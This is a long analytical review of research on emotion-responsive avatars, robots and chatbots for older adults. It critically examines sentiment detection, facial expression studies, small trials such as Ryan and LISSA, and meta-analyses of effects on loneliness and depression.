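Software has particular trouble reading the emotions of some of the people designers most want to help. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, so a person may look blank or sad while feeling cheerful. It can also make the voice quiet and flat. A system that relies on the face or tone of voice could therefore make the same mistake in every conversation. Analysing the person's words is safer in principle, because "I had a lovely morning" means the same in a flat voice, but the speech recogniser must first transcribe them correctly.

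Many people with dementia have trouble finding words or keeping track of a conversation. A vague remark such as "it's that thing again" gives a sentiment classifier very little evidence of how the person feels, though a relative might know from long experience that it means distress.

The text that reaches the classifier can be wrong even when the speaker has neither condition. If the speech recogniser drops "not" from "I'm not happy here", the sentiment reverses. *The EMPATHIC Project* (Torres, Olaso and colleagues, 2019) describes a European project to build a virtual coach for older people, which also produced the recordings of the 78 Spanish speakers. In general tests, the project's early speech recogniser had a word error rate of 26% for Spanish and 52% for Norwegian. Newer recognisers are much better, but quiet or slurred speech is still likely to cause more errors than clear speech.

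López Camuñas and colleagues give no separate results for people with Parkinson's disease or dementia, so their study doesn't show how much worse the errors would be for them. A cautiously designed agent would ask ("You sound a bit low today. Is that right?") instead of acting on a guess. This would suit other users too, as long as it didn't ask too often.

### How older people read an agent's face

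In tests with photographs of human faces, older adults are on average less accurate than younger ones at naming negative expressions, especially anger, fear and sadness. The gap is smaller for happiness. If the same holds for avatars, older users will tend to miss the expressions that matter most for showing sympathy. Sadness and fear, which share brow movements, may be especially hard to tell apart for users with poor eyesight on a small screen.

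There is much less evidence about agents' faces. Yueh, Lin and Lin (2026), in *The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior on Rapport*, had 53 people aged 65 to 85 in Taiwan play a game with two small robots whose faces appeared on a screen. One looked happy and the other unhappy. Afterwards, the participants identified both expressions far more often than chance. If chance was 50%, the reported statistics imply that about 49 of the 53 people correctly identified the happy face and about 47 the unhappy one.

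This was an easy test, because the participants saw the two faces side by side for about 12 minutes and only had to tell happy from unhappy. All had normal cognition and could see the robots' expressions. The result doesn't show whether they could tell sadness from fear, or concern from annoyance.

### A happy robot and an unhappy one

In the game, players took turns performing an action, such as nodding or flapping their wings, and then naming the next player. One robot included the participant by choosing them in 75% of its turns, while the other chose them in only 25% and otherwise chose its fellow robot.

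Overall, participants gave the happy robot higher ratings:

| Rating | Happy face | Unhappy face | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (1–5) | 4.45 | 4.12 | 0.22 |
| Rapport (1–5) | 4.08 | 3.82 | 0.12 |
| Trust (1–6) | 4.79 | 4.61 | 0.08 |

Partial η² (eta squared) is the share of the variation in ratings associated with the expression, after excluding variation explained by the other factors. By the researchers' benchmarks, the effects on acceptance and rapport are large and the effect on trust is medium, but the differences in points on the scale are modest.

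The averages also hide a large difference between the two groups of participants. In the first group, the happy robot included people and the unhappy one left them out. In the second group, the reverse was true.

| Rating | First group: happy, includes | First group: unhappy, leaves out | Second group: happy, leaves out | Second group: unhappy, includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 4.25 | 4.08 | 4.65 | 4.17 |
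| Rapport | 3.74 | 3.77 | 4.44 | 3.88 |
| Trust | 4.48 | 4.66 | 5.13 | 4.55 |

The first group felt no more rapport with the happy robot than with the unhappy one and trusted it slightly less, even though the happy robot was also the one that included them. The happy face's overall advantage in rapport and trust therefore came entirely from the second group. Acceptance was the only measure on which the happy robot scored higher in both groups.

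Yueh and colleagues propose that people pay more attention to a robot's face when its behaviour is unfriendly, so a smile can partly make up for being left out. This is possible, but no participant met both a happy and an unhappy robot that behaved in the same way. The rapport ratings for the two robots that left people out (4.44 and 3.77) therefore came from different people, and one group may simply have rated more generously. The researchers also conclude that being included improved rapport, but average rapport was higher for the robots that left people out (about 4.10) than for those that included them (3.81).

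A happier face improved participants' ratings of the robots, but the robots' expressions had no significant effect on whom participants chose as the next player. Participants more often chose the robot that left them out than the one that included them (6.4 times against 5.3), and several explained that they wanted everyone to have a turn. They seem to have applied a social rule to the machines, as the thesis that computers are social actors predicts.

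The study has two further limits as evidence about avatars that respond to sentiment. First, it compared a happy face with an unhappy one, not a neutral one. The unhappy face had furrowed brows, a wrinkled nose and a raised upper lip, which makes it look closer to disgust than sadness, so people may have disliked it more than they liked the smile. Second, the expressions were fixed in advance and did not respond to what participants said or did. The study therefore gives designers a reason to avoid a hostile-looking face, but it doesn't show that older people benefit when an agent's face follows the conversation.

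### Smiles, jokes and friendly faces

In one study, older adults gave a smiling agent almost the same ratings as a neutral one. Li and Seaborn (2024), in *No Joke*, showed 249 Japanese adults aged 65 to 80 a video of an animated woman called Mikan ("mandarin orange") introducing herself while laughing, smiling or keeping a neutral face. She made a pun on her name in all three versions, and in the laughing version she also told a joke about a computer that felt cold because someone had left Windows open.

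Acceptance averaged 2.9 out of 5 for the laughing version and 2.8 for the other two, with no significant difference (p = .420). Participants could also help train Mikan by writing a sample conversation with her. In every group, 71% to 72% agreed to do so, and the length of their conversations did not differ significantly either. Acceptance correlated with a person's general attitude to technology (0.42) and to intelligent agents (0.45).

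This null result is more convincing than most because each group had at least 69 people and Li and Seaborn registered their plan in advance. But only eight members of the researchers' laboratory had checked that the three expressions were distinguishable, and all eight found the original laughing version a bit unnatural. The researchers then added a hand gesture to the laugh. The older viewers may not have noticed the smile, or may have noticed it and not cared. The study also covers only first impressions, because the agent greeted viewers on video and had nothing to respond to.

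Li and Seaborn's result and the one from Taiwan are compatible. If an unpleasant face lowers ratings more than a pleasant one raises them, a study comparing happy and unhappy faces will find a difference where one comparing smiling and neutral faces finds none. Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern with Furhat, whose mismatched expressions reduced enjoyment and comfort while its matching ones did no better than a blank face.

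The EMPATHIC project seemed at first to show that older people prefer positive expressions. Its researchers showed 45 healthy Italians aged 65 or over four silent ten-second clips of animated agents that appeared to be talking. The optimistic and pragmatic agents scored higher on every measure than the pessimistic and aggressive ones. The participants did not know about these personalities, so the researchers suggested that the agents' facial movements had conveyed them.

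However, the two popular agents were both female and the two unpopular ones both male. Torres and colleagues point out this problem and describe a second experiment, in which two male and two female agents with emotionless faces each spoke a short greeting. Older men and women both preferred the female agents again. The agents' gender alone could therefore explain the first result, although the second experiment doesn't rule out some effect of expression. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show each agent, male or female, with both a positive and a negative expression. One of the two female agents also scored significantly higher than the other, so something else about their looks or voices must matter too.

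### What older people ask for

In interviews, older people do ask for emotional expression. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) reports on design workshops with 28 Swedes aged 66 to 86. The participants watched a researcher chat for two minutes with a Furhat robot running on GPT-3.5, then discussed everyday scenes, such as a woman sitting alone in her kitchen or a mother learning that her daughter is pregnant.

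They wanted a companion robot to express joy or sorrow in words, vary its intonation, and laugh and smile when appropriate. Most found this robot's voice and face "insensitive" and "lacking emotions". One woman complained that the voice had no emotion and that "it just speaks very slowly". The researchers had slowed it to 80% of normal speed so that older listeners could follow it, which may have made the robot seem colder.

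Much of the emotional support that participants wanted involved the robot asking follow-up questions, remembering their grandchildren's names and asking how a brother in hospital was doing. These requests concern cognitive empathy and have little to do with the face. Some participants were sceptical about the whole idea. One man called the robot "a plastic thing", and several thought it would suit people in their nineties better than themselves.

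Nobody in the workshops talked to the robot or lived with it, so the discussions show what people imagine they would want. Most participants (22 of 28) lived with a partner, so they were often guessing what a lonelier person might need. People may also ask for a feature that doesn't help them. When Holly had an emotional voice in the experiment by Loveys and colleagues, younger adults found her more caring but felt less supported.

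A preference for warmth also appears in Mikhailova's (2026) survey, *Myself Reimagined*, which found that older adults emphasised warmth and approachability more, while younger adults emphasised appearance and customisation more. But it asked about avatars that represent the users themselves, and people may want different things from one that talks to them.

In *Human–Avatar Interaction*, Jahn, Renardias and colleagues (2025) introduced 14 older people in a residential care home, over two rounds, to Ann-Sophie, a photorealistic avatar designed for everyday conversation. Some liked her lifelike features, while others found her emotionally distant. A clear voice that responded promptly kept people engaged more than realism did. In a related paper, *Differences in Human–Avatar Interactions of Older Adults Depend on the Presentation Setting* (2025), the same team found that older people's interactions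 with an avatar also depended on the setting and on their health.

Fourteen people are too few to show which features matter most, and the study did not vary Ann-Sophie's expression separately. But a user who can't make out the words, or who waits several seconds for each answer, is unlikely to gain much from better facial expressions. Some people also need time before they can pay attention to an agent's face. After 176 people had tried the EMPATHIC coach, Torres and colleagues reported that many people over 65 found the idea of a virtual agent frightening, and that participants needed about ten minutes to lose their fear. A test that lasts a few minutes may therefore measure nervousness as much as any response to the agent's expressions.

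## What have trials of emotion-responsive companions for older people found?

Most of the older people in the studies above met an agent only once, but in late 2018, ten residents of a senior community in Colorado talked to a social robot called Ryan six times over three weeks. *Artificial Emotional Intelligence in Socially Assistive Robots for Older Adults* (Abdollahi, Mahoor and colleagues, 2022) compared a version of Ryan that responded to the residents' emotions with one that did not.

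### How Ryan combines words and faces

Ryan is a robot that DreamFace Technologies makes for older people with depression or dementia. It has a torso, a moving neck and a rear-projected animated face. Four of the five researchers listed the company among their affiliations, so they had an interest in a good result.

A camera in Ryan's head takes ten images a second, and a classifier labels the user's face in each as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). The researchers trained the classifier on a large collection of face images and then tuned it on about 44,000 images of people over 50, which should reduce errors caused by training mostly on younger faces. It labeled about 80% of its training images correctly, so its accuracy on new faces was probably lower.

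A single image can catch a blink or a yawn. Ryan therefore averages the last 30 images (three seconds) and gives the recent ones more weight. If the oldest image is number 1 and the newest is number 30, the weight of image i is:

wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + 30) = i / 465

Suppose a woman looks neutral for two seconds and then smiles for one. The ten smiling images are numbers 21 to 30, and their weights add up to 255 / 465, or 0.55, of the total. In an ordinary average, their share would be only 0.33, so the weighting helps Ryan react quickly to a new smile.

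A sentiment program also scores the transcript of what the user said, from −1 to +1. It learned from sentences in film reviews, which are quite unlike an older person's small talk about pets or cooking. Ryan then averages the two scores:

combined score = 0.5 × text sentiment + 0.5 × facial valence

For example, one participant told Ryan, "Very extraordinary I like it." His words scored 0.97 and his face 0.25, which averaged to a combined score of 0.61. The researchers chose equal weights after tests in their lab and say that finding the best weights would take more experiments.

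The combined score helps select Ryan's reply from a script of 2,342 questions and answers. For example, Ryan asks how playing cards makes someone feel. If the answer seems negative, Ryan says, "I'm sorry to hear that!" If it seems positive, Ryan remarks that the person looked content, and if neutral, Ryan asks, "What makes you feel this way?"

Ryan's facial expression depends only on the user's. It mirrors smiles but shows compassion when the user's expression is negative, so it does not mirror a user's anger. The sentiment of the user's words affects what Ryan says but not its expression. Abdollahi and colleagues leave expressions that follow the conversation to future work, so their trial does not test a text-driven face like those of E3VA and Emo-H2A.

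### How averaging can hide sadness

The paper opens with an imaginary nursing home resident, Katie, who tells her robot that she is doing fine but looks sad. The robot points out that she isn't smiling, and Katie admits that a joke might cheer her up. Ryan's formula would miss the mismatch between her words and her face, because a positive score and a negative one cancel out. The scores in the first two rows below are invented, and the third row comes from the trial.

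| What the person says | Text | Face | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm fine", with a sad face | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "It's Tuesday", with a neutral face | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I had fun" | +0.75 | −0.37 | +0.19 | 1.12 |

Katie gets the same combined score as someone who has just named the day of the week. Ryan's face might look compassionate because it follows her expression, but the script would treat her answer as neutral.

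The man who said "I had fun" had a clearly negative facial score, but his combined score was slightly positive. Ryan treats facial scores between −0.1 and +0.1 as neutral. If the same limits apply to the combined score, an empathic Ryan would have answered him as though he were content. (He was talking to the non-empathic version that day, so his score made no difference.)

A program could catch such cases by comparing the two scores before averaging them and asking a question whenever they differed by more than, for example, 0.8. But the man may have had fun, and the classifier may have misread his face. In one group's first three sessions, the classifier labelled 50.9% of expressions as negative, although the median mood rating after a session, across the whole trial, was 9 out of 10. Many of those expressions probably came from people who were concentrating or at rest, and they would soon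 tire of a robot that told them they weren't smiling.

### Ten residents and two versions of Ryan

The participants were 65 to 93 years old, and seven of them were women. All had early-stage dementia or were suspected of having it. On a cognitive test, nine scored in the range for mild impairment and one in the range for dementia. Each had two 15-minute sessions a week. Five used the non-empathic version of Ryan for three sessions and then the empathic one, while the other five used them in the opposite order. The non-empathic version showed no facial expressions and followed a script that took no account of the user's emotions. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that there were two versions.

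People said slightly more to the empathic Ryan, averaging 4.11 words per reply against 3.71 with the other version (p = .001). Abdollahi and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, but the difference is only about one extra word every two or three replies. The two versions also said different things, and an open question such as "What makes you feel this way?" invites a longer answer even from someone who doesn't feel engaged.

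The measure may be unreliable. The reported statistics imply more than 12,000 replies, which is about 200 per session or one every four or five seconds. The speech recogniser probably split many answers into pieces. It treated long pauses as the end of a sentence, so Ryan sometimes interrupted people. One woman asked for "a chance to finish what I am saying".

Neither the valence of participants' faces (p = .446) nor the sentiment of their words (p = .958) differed significantly between versions of Ryan. Both groups showed a higher share of positive expressions with the empathic version (29.7% against 25.7% in one group, 45.0% against 33.3% in the other). A small effect is possible, but ten people are too few to establish one. People may also smile back at a smiling robot out of politeness.

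Even a large difference between the versions would not have shown that Ryan's facial expressions were responsible, because the empathic version also adapted its dialogue to the user's emotions. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare four versions: one with both the expressive face and the responsive script, one with only the expressive face, one with only the responsive script, and one with neither.

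### Mood, depression and empathy ratings

Participants rated their mood before and after each session by pointing to a face on a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The median rose from 7 to 9 (p < .001). This result covers both versions of Ryan, and Abdollahi and colleagues report no test of whether mood rose more with the empathic one.

The two-point rise is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after change with no control group. The photographs, videos and music that Ryan presented could have lifted participants' mood, as could a visit from the research team. Participants may also have given higher ratings out of politeness after 15 minutes with the robot. The p-value makes the result look more certain than it is. Ten pairs of scores could not have produced one that small, so the test must have treated the ten participants' repeated sessions as independent observations.

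The researchers also measured depression before the first session and after the last, using two questionnaires. On each questionnaire, seven of the ten participants improved. On the Geriatric Depression Scale, which runs from 0 to 30, the average fell by 1.9 points. Most of that came from one woman, whose score fell from 18 to 2. Without her, the average fall was 0.3 points. The two questionnaires also gave conflicting results for some people. Another woman's score worsened by five points on the geriatric scale and improved by one on the other.

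The study had no group without a robot to show how the scores would have changed anyway. People who join a study partly because they are depressed often score better a few weeks later without any help, since they tend to join at a low point. Everyone had also met both versions by the second test, so the scores can't show which version helped more.

The exit survey has the same problem, because participants answered it after three sessions with each version of Ryan. They gave an average rating of 4.57 out of 5 to a statement about Ryan empathising with them, but that could reflect the empathic version, the non-empathic one or the whole experience. Asking for the rating after the third session, when each group had met only one version, would have allowed a comparison.

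The survey and interviews suggest that residents noticed Ryan's expressions and liked them. In the survey, 73% said Ryan's communication and expressions had changed after the third session. Several people mentioned the smile without being asked about it specifically. One woman said, "When she wasn't smiling she was kind of crummy," and another wanted the smiles to last longer.

A staff member reported that one man who had stopped eating in the dining room was smiling, laughing and joining in community life after the study. His scores on the two depression questionnaires had improved by only one and three points. She may have seen a change that the questionnaires did not detect, or she may have hoped to see one because she knew he had been talking to the robot.

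### An exercise coach with more or less empathy

In *A virtual coach with more or less empathy*, Chauvin, Clavel and colleagues (2023) tested an animated coach called Jean, an athletic man of about 60, on 48 French adults aged 50 or over (average age 64) who felt they didn't exercise enough. Participants picked one of two to five replies at each turn, which avoided the problem of misread emotions because designers had matched Jean's expressions to the replies in advance. If the reply expressed fear, for example, Jean looked sorry.

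The researchers randomly assigned 16 people to each of three conditions. The empathic Jean used motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people explore their own reasons for changing. He restated what users had said and asked permission before moving on. The "directed" Jean turned negative statements into positive ones, left no room for doubts and used phrases such as "here we go". He also had a bigger smile and made larger arm movements. The third group used a website with the same information and a few short clips of Jean.

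| Rating | Empathic Jean | Directed Jean |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.70 |
| Benevolence (0–3) | 2.60 | 2.71 |
| Credibility (0–3) | 2.54 | 2.15 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.90 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract reports that people tended to find the empathic coach more empathetic and trustworthy. With 16 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, or 0.9 points on the empathy scale. The observed difference was 0.18 points. Empathy may have had a modest effect that the study was too small to detect.

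The abstract also reports that the empathic coach significantly raised people's confidence in overcoming obstacles to exercise. Confidence rose by 0.65 points on a ten-point scale with the empathic coach, 0.40 with the directed coach and 0.23 with the website. Only the first rise was significant. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the two coaches, so these results do not show that the empathic coach worked better.

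Participants' physical activity rose by similar amounts in all three groups over the following month. Only intrinsic motivation, the wish to exercise for its own sake, differed significantly between conditions, rising slightly with the empathic coach and falling slightly with the website (p < .05). This difference can't be attributed to Jean's face, because the website had no conversation either.

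Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two coaches may have been too subtle. They had reason to expect older people to notice it, because in a 2018 experiment they cite, older adults found an agent more empathic when it smiled and nodded or looked sad. But the directed version of Jean also smiled, and more broadly than the empathic version. The trial therefore compared two expressive coaches with different manners, and a coach with a still face might have scored lower than both.

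Some designers favour a constantly positive agent. *What Are You Looking Forward to?* calls deliberate positivity a promising strategy for conversational agents that support older adults. Jean's users gave no sign of minding the positivity, but they were there to talk about exercise, and someone who has just lost her husband may want a different response.

### Companions that start the conversation

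Ryan and Jean met people at arranged times. In a pilot study described in *Addressing loneliness and isolation in older adults*, Ring, Bickmore and others instead placed an animated agent in the homes of 14 isolated older people for a week, where it offered empathic feedback and company. The agent reduced loneliness more when a motion sensor prompted it to start conversations than when it waited for the person to begin.

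This finding concerns who starts the conversation, so it gives no evidence that the agent's expressions helped. The simplest explanation is that people talked more to an agent that spoke first. Loneliness fell more among those who spent more time with it, which fits this, but people who already felt better may have been more inclined to chat. The lower loneliness scores after only a week may also have reflected a temporary good mood. The sample was only 14 people, and a later review, *Interventions that have potential to help older adults living with social frailty*, reports 12.

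Two other studies listed in the same review did not find that animated companions reduced loneliness in older people. In a 2005 study by Bickmore and colleagues, loneliness did not change among 21 people. In a 2018 trial with 44 people, Sidner and colleagues tested an always-on companion, either an on-screen agent or a robot, and found no significant difference in loneliness from a control group, though the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit. Some participants said in interviews that the companion kept them company, while others found daily conversations an inconvenience.

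Some older people dislike being approached by a machine. Irfan and colleagues cite studies in which users found proactive robots talkative, intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence. A sensor can detect that a woman has entered the kitchen, but not whether she wants company. An agent that starts conversations would need to let her decline easily, and should probably start fewer after she has declined several times.

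### Nine people's sentiment over several weeks

*Discourse Behavior of Older Adults Interacting with a Dialogue Agent Competent* (Razavi, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) analysed 72 sessions in which nine people aged 60 or over talked to an avatar called LISSA. Each person had seven to nine sessions over three to four weeks, mostly at home. LISSA's character was a 65-year-old widow who had moved to the city to live with her daughter. She led conversations on 27 topics and gave people feedback on their eye contact, smiling, speaking volume and what they said.

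The researchers scored each reply with VADER, a sentiment program that adds up stored scores for emotional words. The averages on a scale from −1 to +1 varied by topic:

| Topic | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| Health | 0.76 |
| Travel | 0.74 |
| Growing older | 0.37 |
| Managing money | 0.32 |
| Family | 0.05 |

These scores would be a poor guide for an avatar's facial expressions. Family was the most neutral topic in the table, so an avatar that followed the scores would show little expression when discussing it, even though those conversations may include a partner's death or children moving away. The high score for health may partly reflect words such as "healthy" and "well", which a program can count as positive even when someone is describing an illness. Replies about growing older varied so widely that Razavi and colleagues consider the average meaningless.

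Sentiment was also stronger, in either direction, on more intimate topics. Its average strength was 0.43 on easy topics such as the weather, and 0.63 on hard ones such as life goals. Razavi and colleagues conclude that intimate topics bring out stronger feelings. That is plausible, but people also gave longer replies to them, averaging 58 words against 33, and VADER tends to give longer texts more extreme scores. If S is the sum of the word scores, the final score is:

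score = S / √(S² + 15)

A reply with one positive word worth 2 points scores 0.46, one with two such words scores 0.72, and one with three scores 0.84. A person can therefore seem more emotional just by saying the same kind of thing at greater length. An avatar that used these scores to set the strength of its expression might react more to talkative people than to unhappy ones.

Participants' replies grew longer from session to session, which Razavi and colleagues attribute to growing comfort with LISSA. The topics also became more intimate over the weeks, but that can't fully explain the trend, because replies lengthened even among topics of medium difficulty. The trend was clear in only five of the nine participants. Participants' sentiment also became slightly more positive relative to LISSA's. These conversations had no comparison group, so that change could be due to the topics, growing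 familiarity or something else in participants' lives.

The tone of LISSA's remarks was weakly correlated with the tone of the replies (r = 0.23), accounting for only about 5% of the variation. A cheerful question about a holiday might get a cheerful answer whoever asked it, so the correlation gives little reason to think that an avatar can improve people's mood by sounding positive.

The project also included a small randomised trial of social skills. Psychologists rated participants in role-plays before and after the programme. The nine people who practised with LISSA improved in eye contact and facial expressivity, while the ten who used online reading material and videos did not improve significantly. Better social skills might eventually help someone make friends, but the improvement most likely came from LISSA's coaching in these skills rather than from its face, which the trial did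 not vary.

### Companions on the market and recent reviews

ElliQ, a desktop robot with a screen, shows how hard it is to evaluate a commercial companion. It makes small talk, offers games and reminders, and encourages people to contact their families. According to Irfan and colleagues, 80% of 173 users agreed after 30 days that they felt less lonely with it. This result is self-reported, has no comparison group, and reflects everything ElliQ does, including putting users in touch with relatives. The manufacturer also updates the software every three to four weeks, so the robot may change during a study.

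Some of the more promising recent results come from devices that do not depend on a human-like face. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, from September 2026, finds the clearest evidence for conversational and voice-based systems. In one study it describes, 291 older people living alone had access to a smart speaker, and frequent use was associated with less loneliness two months later. Participants chose how often to use it, so frequent users may have differed from the others in health or sociability. None of these studies compared the same companion with and without a face, so they do not show that a face is useless.

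The trials of Ryan and Jean come closest to testing emotional responsiveness with older people, but in both cases the words changed together with the face. The trials by Ring and Sidner varied other things. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a 2026 review of agents for older people without cognitive impairment, states that it "remains unclear" which features make an agent feel like a companion. Its exploratory analysis suggests that robots may reduce loneliness somewhat more than agents without a body, though robots differ from on-screen agents in many ways besides the face. The review also cites research in which expressions, gestures and gaze strengthened the sense of companionship.

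Some people treat a device as company even when it shows little or no emotion. The review describes a study of a voice assistant in which lonelier people were more likely to greet the device as they would a person, and those who did became less lonely later. The greeting may have been a sign of a helpful bond, but these people also started out lonelier, so their scores had more room to fall.

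## Do conversational agents reduce loneliness and depression in later life?

Most trials of companions for older people are too small to show much on their own. The Ryan study had ten participants, and the home study by Ring, Bickmore and others had 14. Meta-analyses combine many such studies into a single estimate, but two from 2026 seem to disagree. Satake and colleagues' *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* found both loneliness and depression improved. In *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues found a small effect on depression and could not tell whether there was any effect on loneliness.

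### Two kinds of effect size

| | Satake and colleagues | Gou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 17 studies of several designs | 8 randomised trials, 611 people |
| Participants | No cognitive impairment | Dementia or mild impairment in 5 of the 8 |
| Comparison | The same people before and after | People with and without the technology, afterwards |
| Loneliness | 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), 10 studies | −0.67 (−2.57 to 1.23), 3 trials |
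| Depression | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.60), 9 studies | −0.25 (−0.48 to −0.02), 7 trials |

The signs differ only because the teams set up their calculations differently. Improvement is positive in the first column and negative in the second. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

Satake and colleagues divided each group's average change by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the individual changes. If loneliness fell by 3.5 points on average and the changes had a standard deviation of 10, the effect would be 0.35. This calculation requires the correlation between first and second scores, which none of the studies reported, so the researchers assumed 0.5. The results hardly changed when they tried 0.3 and 0.7.

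For each trial, Gou and colleagues divided the difference between the two groups' final scores by the standard deviation of the scores. An effect of −0.25 means that people who used the technology finished, on average, a quarter of a standard deviation below those who did not. This would be a difference of one point on a 15-point depression scale with a standard deviation of 4.

The interval for loneliness in the second review runs from a benefit larger than almost any psychological treatment achieves to serious harm. It is this wide because the three trials disagreed strongly and the researchers used a cautious method that widens the interval when there are few trials. The usual method would have given roughly −1.5 to 0.2, which also includes zero. Three trials with 190 people are too little evidence to tell whether these technologies reduce loneliness, so the result does not show that they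 fail to.

The first review's estimates look more precise, but its studies were weak. Satake and colleagues rated one of the 17 studies as high quality, ten as moderate and six as low. None blinded its outcome assessors, so whoever recorded the results could know who had used the agent. Scores on the 15-point Geriatric Depression Scale fell by an average of 1.3 points, but even by a lenient standard, a single person's score has to change by about 1.95 points before the change clearly exceeds measurement error.

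### Why scores improve without an agent

People who join a study at a low point, as some of Ryan's users may have done, tend to score closer to their normal level the next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose older people in a town average 4 on a depression scale, and a study recruits people who average 7. If the correlation between a person's scores a few months apart is 0.6, the expected second average is:

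4 + 0.6 × (7 − 4) = 5.8

In this invented example, depression appears to fall by 1.2 points without any intervention, which is close to the 1.3 points in the review. The effect would be smaller in studies that did not specifically recruit unhappy people.

Attention from researchers and politeness towards them, which could also have raised the mood ratings in Ryan's trial, add to the apparent improvement.

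Control groups show how large the combined effect of these influences can be. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* found that people who did not get the therapy in 280 trials improved by 0.51 on average, with 0.37 for those on waiting lists and 0.64 for those who received usual care. Satake and colleagues' 0.46 for depression lies between the waiting-list and usual-care figures. The comparison is rough, since people in therapy trials usually start out more depressed and so have more room to improve, but it shows that 0.46 without a control group is weak evidence of a benefit. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* found a more extreme difference for counselling sessions after traumatic events at work, with an effect of −1.78 in before-and-after studies and −0.05 in randomised trials.

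Randomisation controls for regression to the mean, because both groups regress equally, but it controls for the effect of attention only if the control group gets similar attention. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the diary. These results are a poor guide to how older people would respond, but the design would suit them well. *The HEAL-HOA Dual Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison among lonely older people in Hong Kong, testing two psychological treatments by telephone against friendly calls of the same number and length. If a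 companion agent reduced loneliness more than such calls did, that would be strong evidence that its benefit went beyond attention.

### What the eight trials tested

The phrase "conversational and socially assistive agents" suggests something like Ryan or ElliQ. The list of trials that Gou and colleagues pooled is much more mixed:

| What participants used | Country | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
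| Cognitive training software | Spain | 142 | Depression |
| Cognitive training with a humanoid robot, Sil-Bot | South Korea | 135 | Depression |
| PARO, a robotic seal, in groups | Taiwan | 118 | Both |
| PIO, a social robot, for people with dementia | South Korea | 66 | Depression |
| Voice-based conversational system | United States | 50 | Both |
| PARO, individually | Australia | 43 | Depression |
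| Pepper, a humanoid robot | United Kingdom | 33 | Loneliness |
| Companion robot for people with dementia | New Zealand | 24 | Depression |

The largest trial tested computer-based memory and attention exercises. The largest of the three loneliness trials used PARO, which responds to stroking but cannot hold a conversation. Only the American and British trials, with 83 of the 611 participants, clearly tested a conversational companion. The review mentions emotion-related behaviour for only one machine, Sil-Bot, which ran cognitive training. The pooled trials therefore provide some evidence about giving older people interactive technology, but almost none about facial expression.

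The other review has a similar gap. Of its 17 studies, nine used robots, four used voice assistants, two used chatbots and two used an on-screen character. The combined figures include at most one of the two on-screen character studies, because the report of Ring and Bickmore's home study lacked the averages needed for pooling. The only study with a language model was left out for the same reason. Both of the review's estimates therefore describe older, mostly scripted systems, and today's models might do better or worse.

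### Robots against voices, training against company

Satake and colleagues' exploratory analysis found a larger effect for robots (0.48, four studies) than for agents without a body (0.27, six studies). The difference is too uncertain to count in favour of giving agents faces, since the interval for robots runs from 0.02 to 0.94 and easily includes 0.27. Calculated roughly from the two intervals, the difference is 0.2, with a range from about −0.3 to 0.7.

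In the other review, programmes built around cognitive training reduced depression by 0.40 (0.19 to 0.62), while those built around companionship had almost no effect (−0.07, interval −0.47 to 0.33, where negative values mean less depression). The intervals again overlap, and companionship could still have a benefit of 0.40. Gou and colleagues suggest that companionship may have done poorly because AI cannot yet match human empathy and older people notice this. That explanation fits chatbots better than robotic seals. Training sessions also give people a timetable, a task and often a group to do it with, any of which could improve their mood.

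Earlier trials give another reason to doubt that conversation is essential. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) describes previous tests of three robots in care facilities. Residents became less lonely with PARO and with AIBO, a robotic dog, but their loneliness did not change significantly with Pepper, which talks.

### A cook, a peer and a digital pet

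Two studies of on-screen characters come closer to the subject of avatars, though less close than their titles suggest.

In *Use and Effect of Embodied Conversational Agents for Improving Eating Behavior*, Kramer, van Velsen and colleagues (2022) tested a Dutch web service called PACO on people aged 65 or over who lived alone. Its two characters were Herman, a cook who gave advice about food, and Ellen, a peer who gave advice about social life. The researchers randomly assigned people to start at once or after four weeks on a waiting list, and everyone had access for eight weeks.

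Of the 51 people who joined, 19 stopped using the service or never began. Among the 32 who finished, neither eating habits (p = .85) nor loneliness (p = .99) changed significantly. Although the trial was randomised, these tests compared people's scores before, during and after use, so its main results are also pre–post changes. Such comparisons usually overstate a product's benefit, which makes the lack of change here stronger evidence against one. A benefit among the people who dropped out seems unlikely, but with only 32 people finishing, the study could have missed a small effect.

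Herman and Ellen were static cartoons that communicated only in text. Users spent 85% of their time on the food diary, and in interviews most were neutral about the characters or had not noticed them. Six people liked them, and three found them childish. Weekly use fell from about 70 minutes to 22. The study is a fair test of PACO but not of an expressive avatar, because a still drawing beside a food diary gives people little to respond to. Many participants also said they already had plenty of social contact, which leaves less loneliness to reduce.

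The second study, *A Protocol-Driven, Bedside Digital Conversational Agent to Support Nurse Teams* (Bott, Wexler and colleagues, 2019), had a livelier character and a better result. Forty-one hospital patients in New York received a tablet with an animated dog or cat that responded to stroking, shed tears and showed emotions that fitted the conversation. Another 54 had no avatar but received a 15-minute visit from a student each day. On a scale from 3 to 9, loneliness fell from 4.98 to 3.76 with the avatar and from 4.72 to 4.35 without it (p = .01). Depression did not differ significantly between the groups, though patients stayed only about four days and few had many symptoms to begin with.

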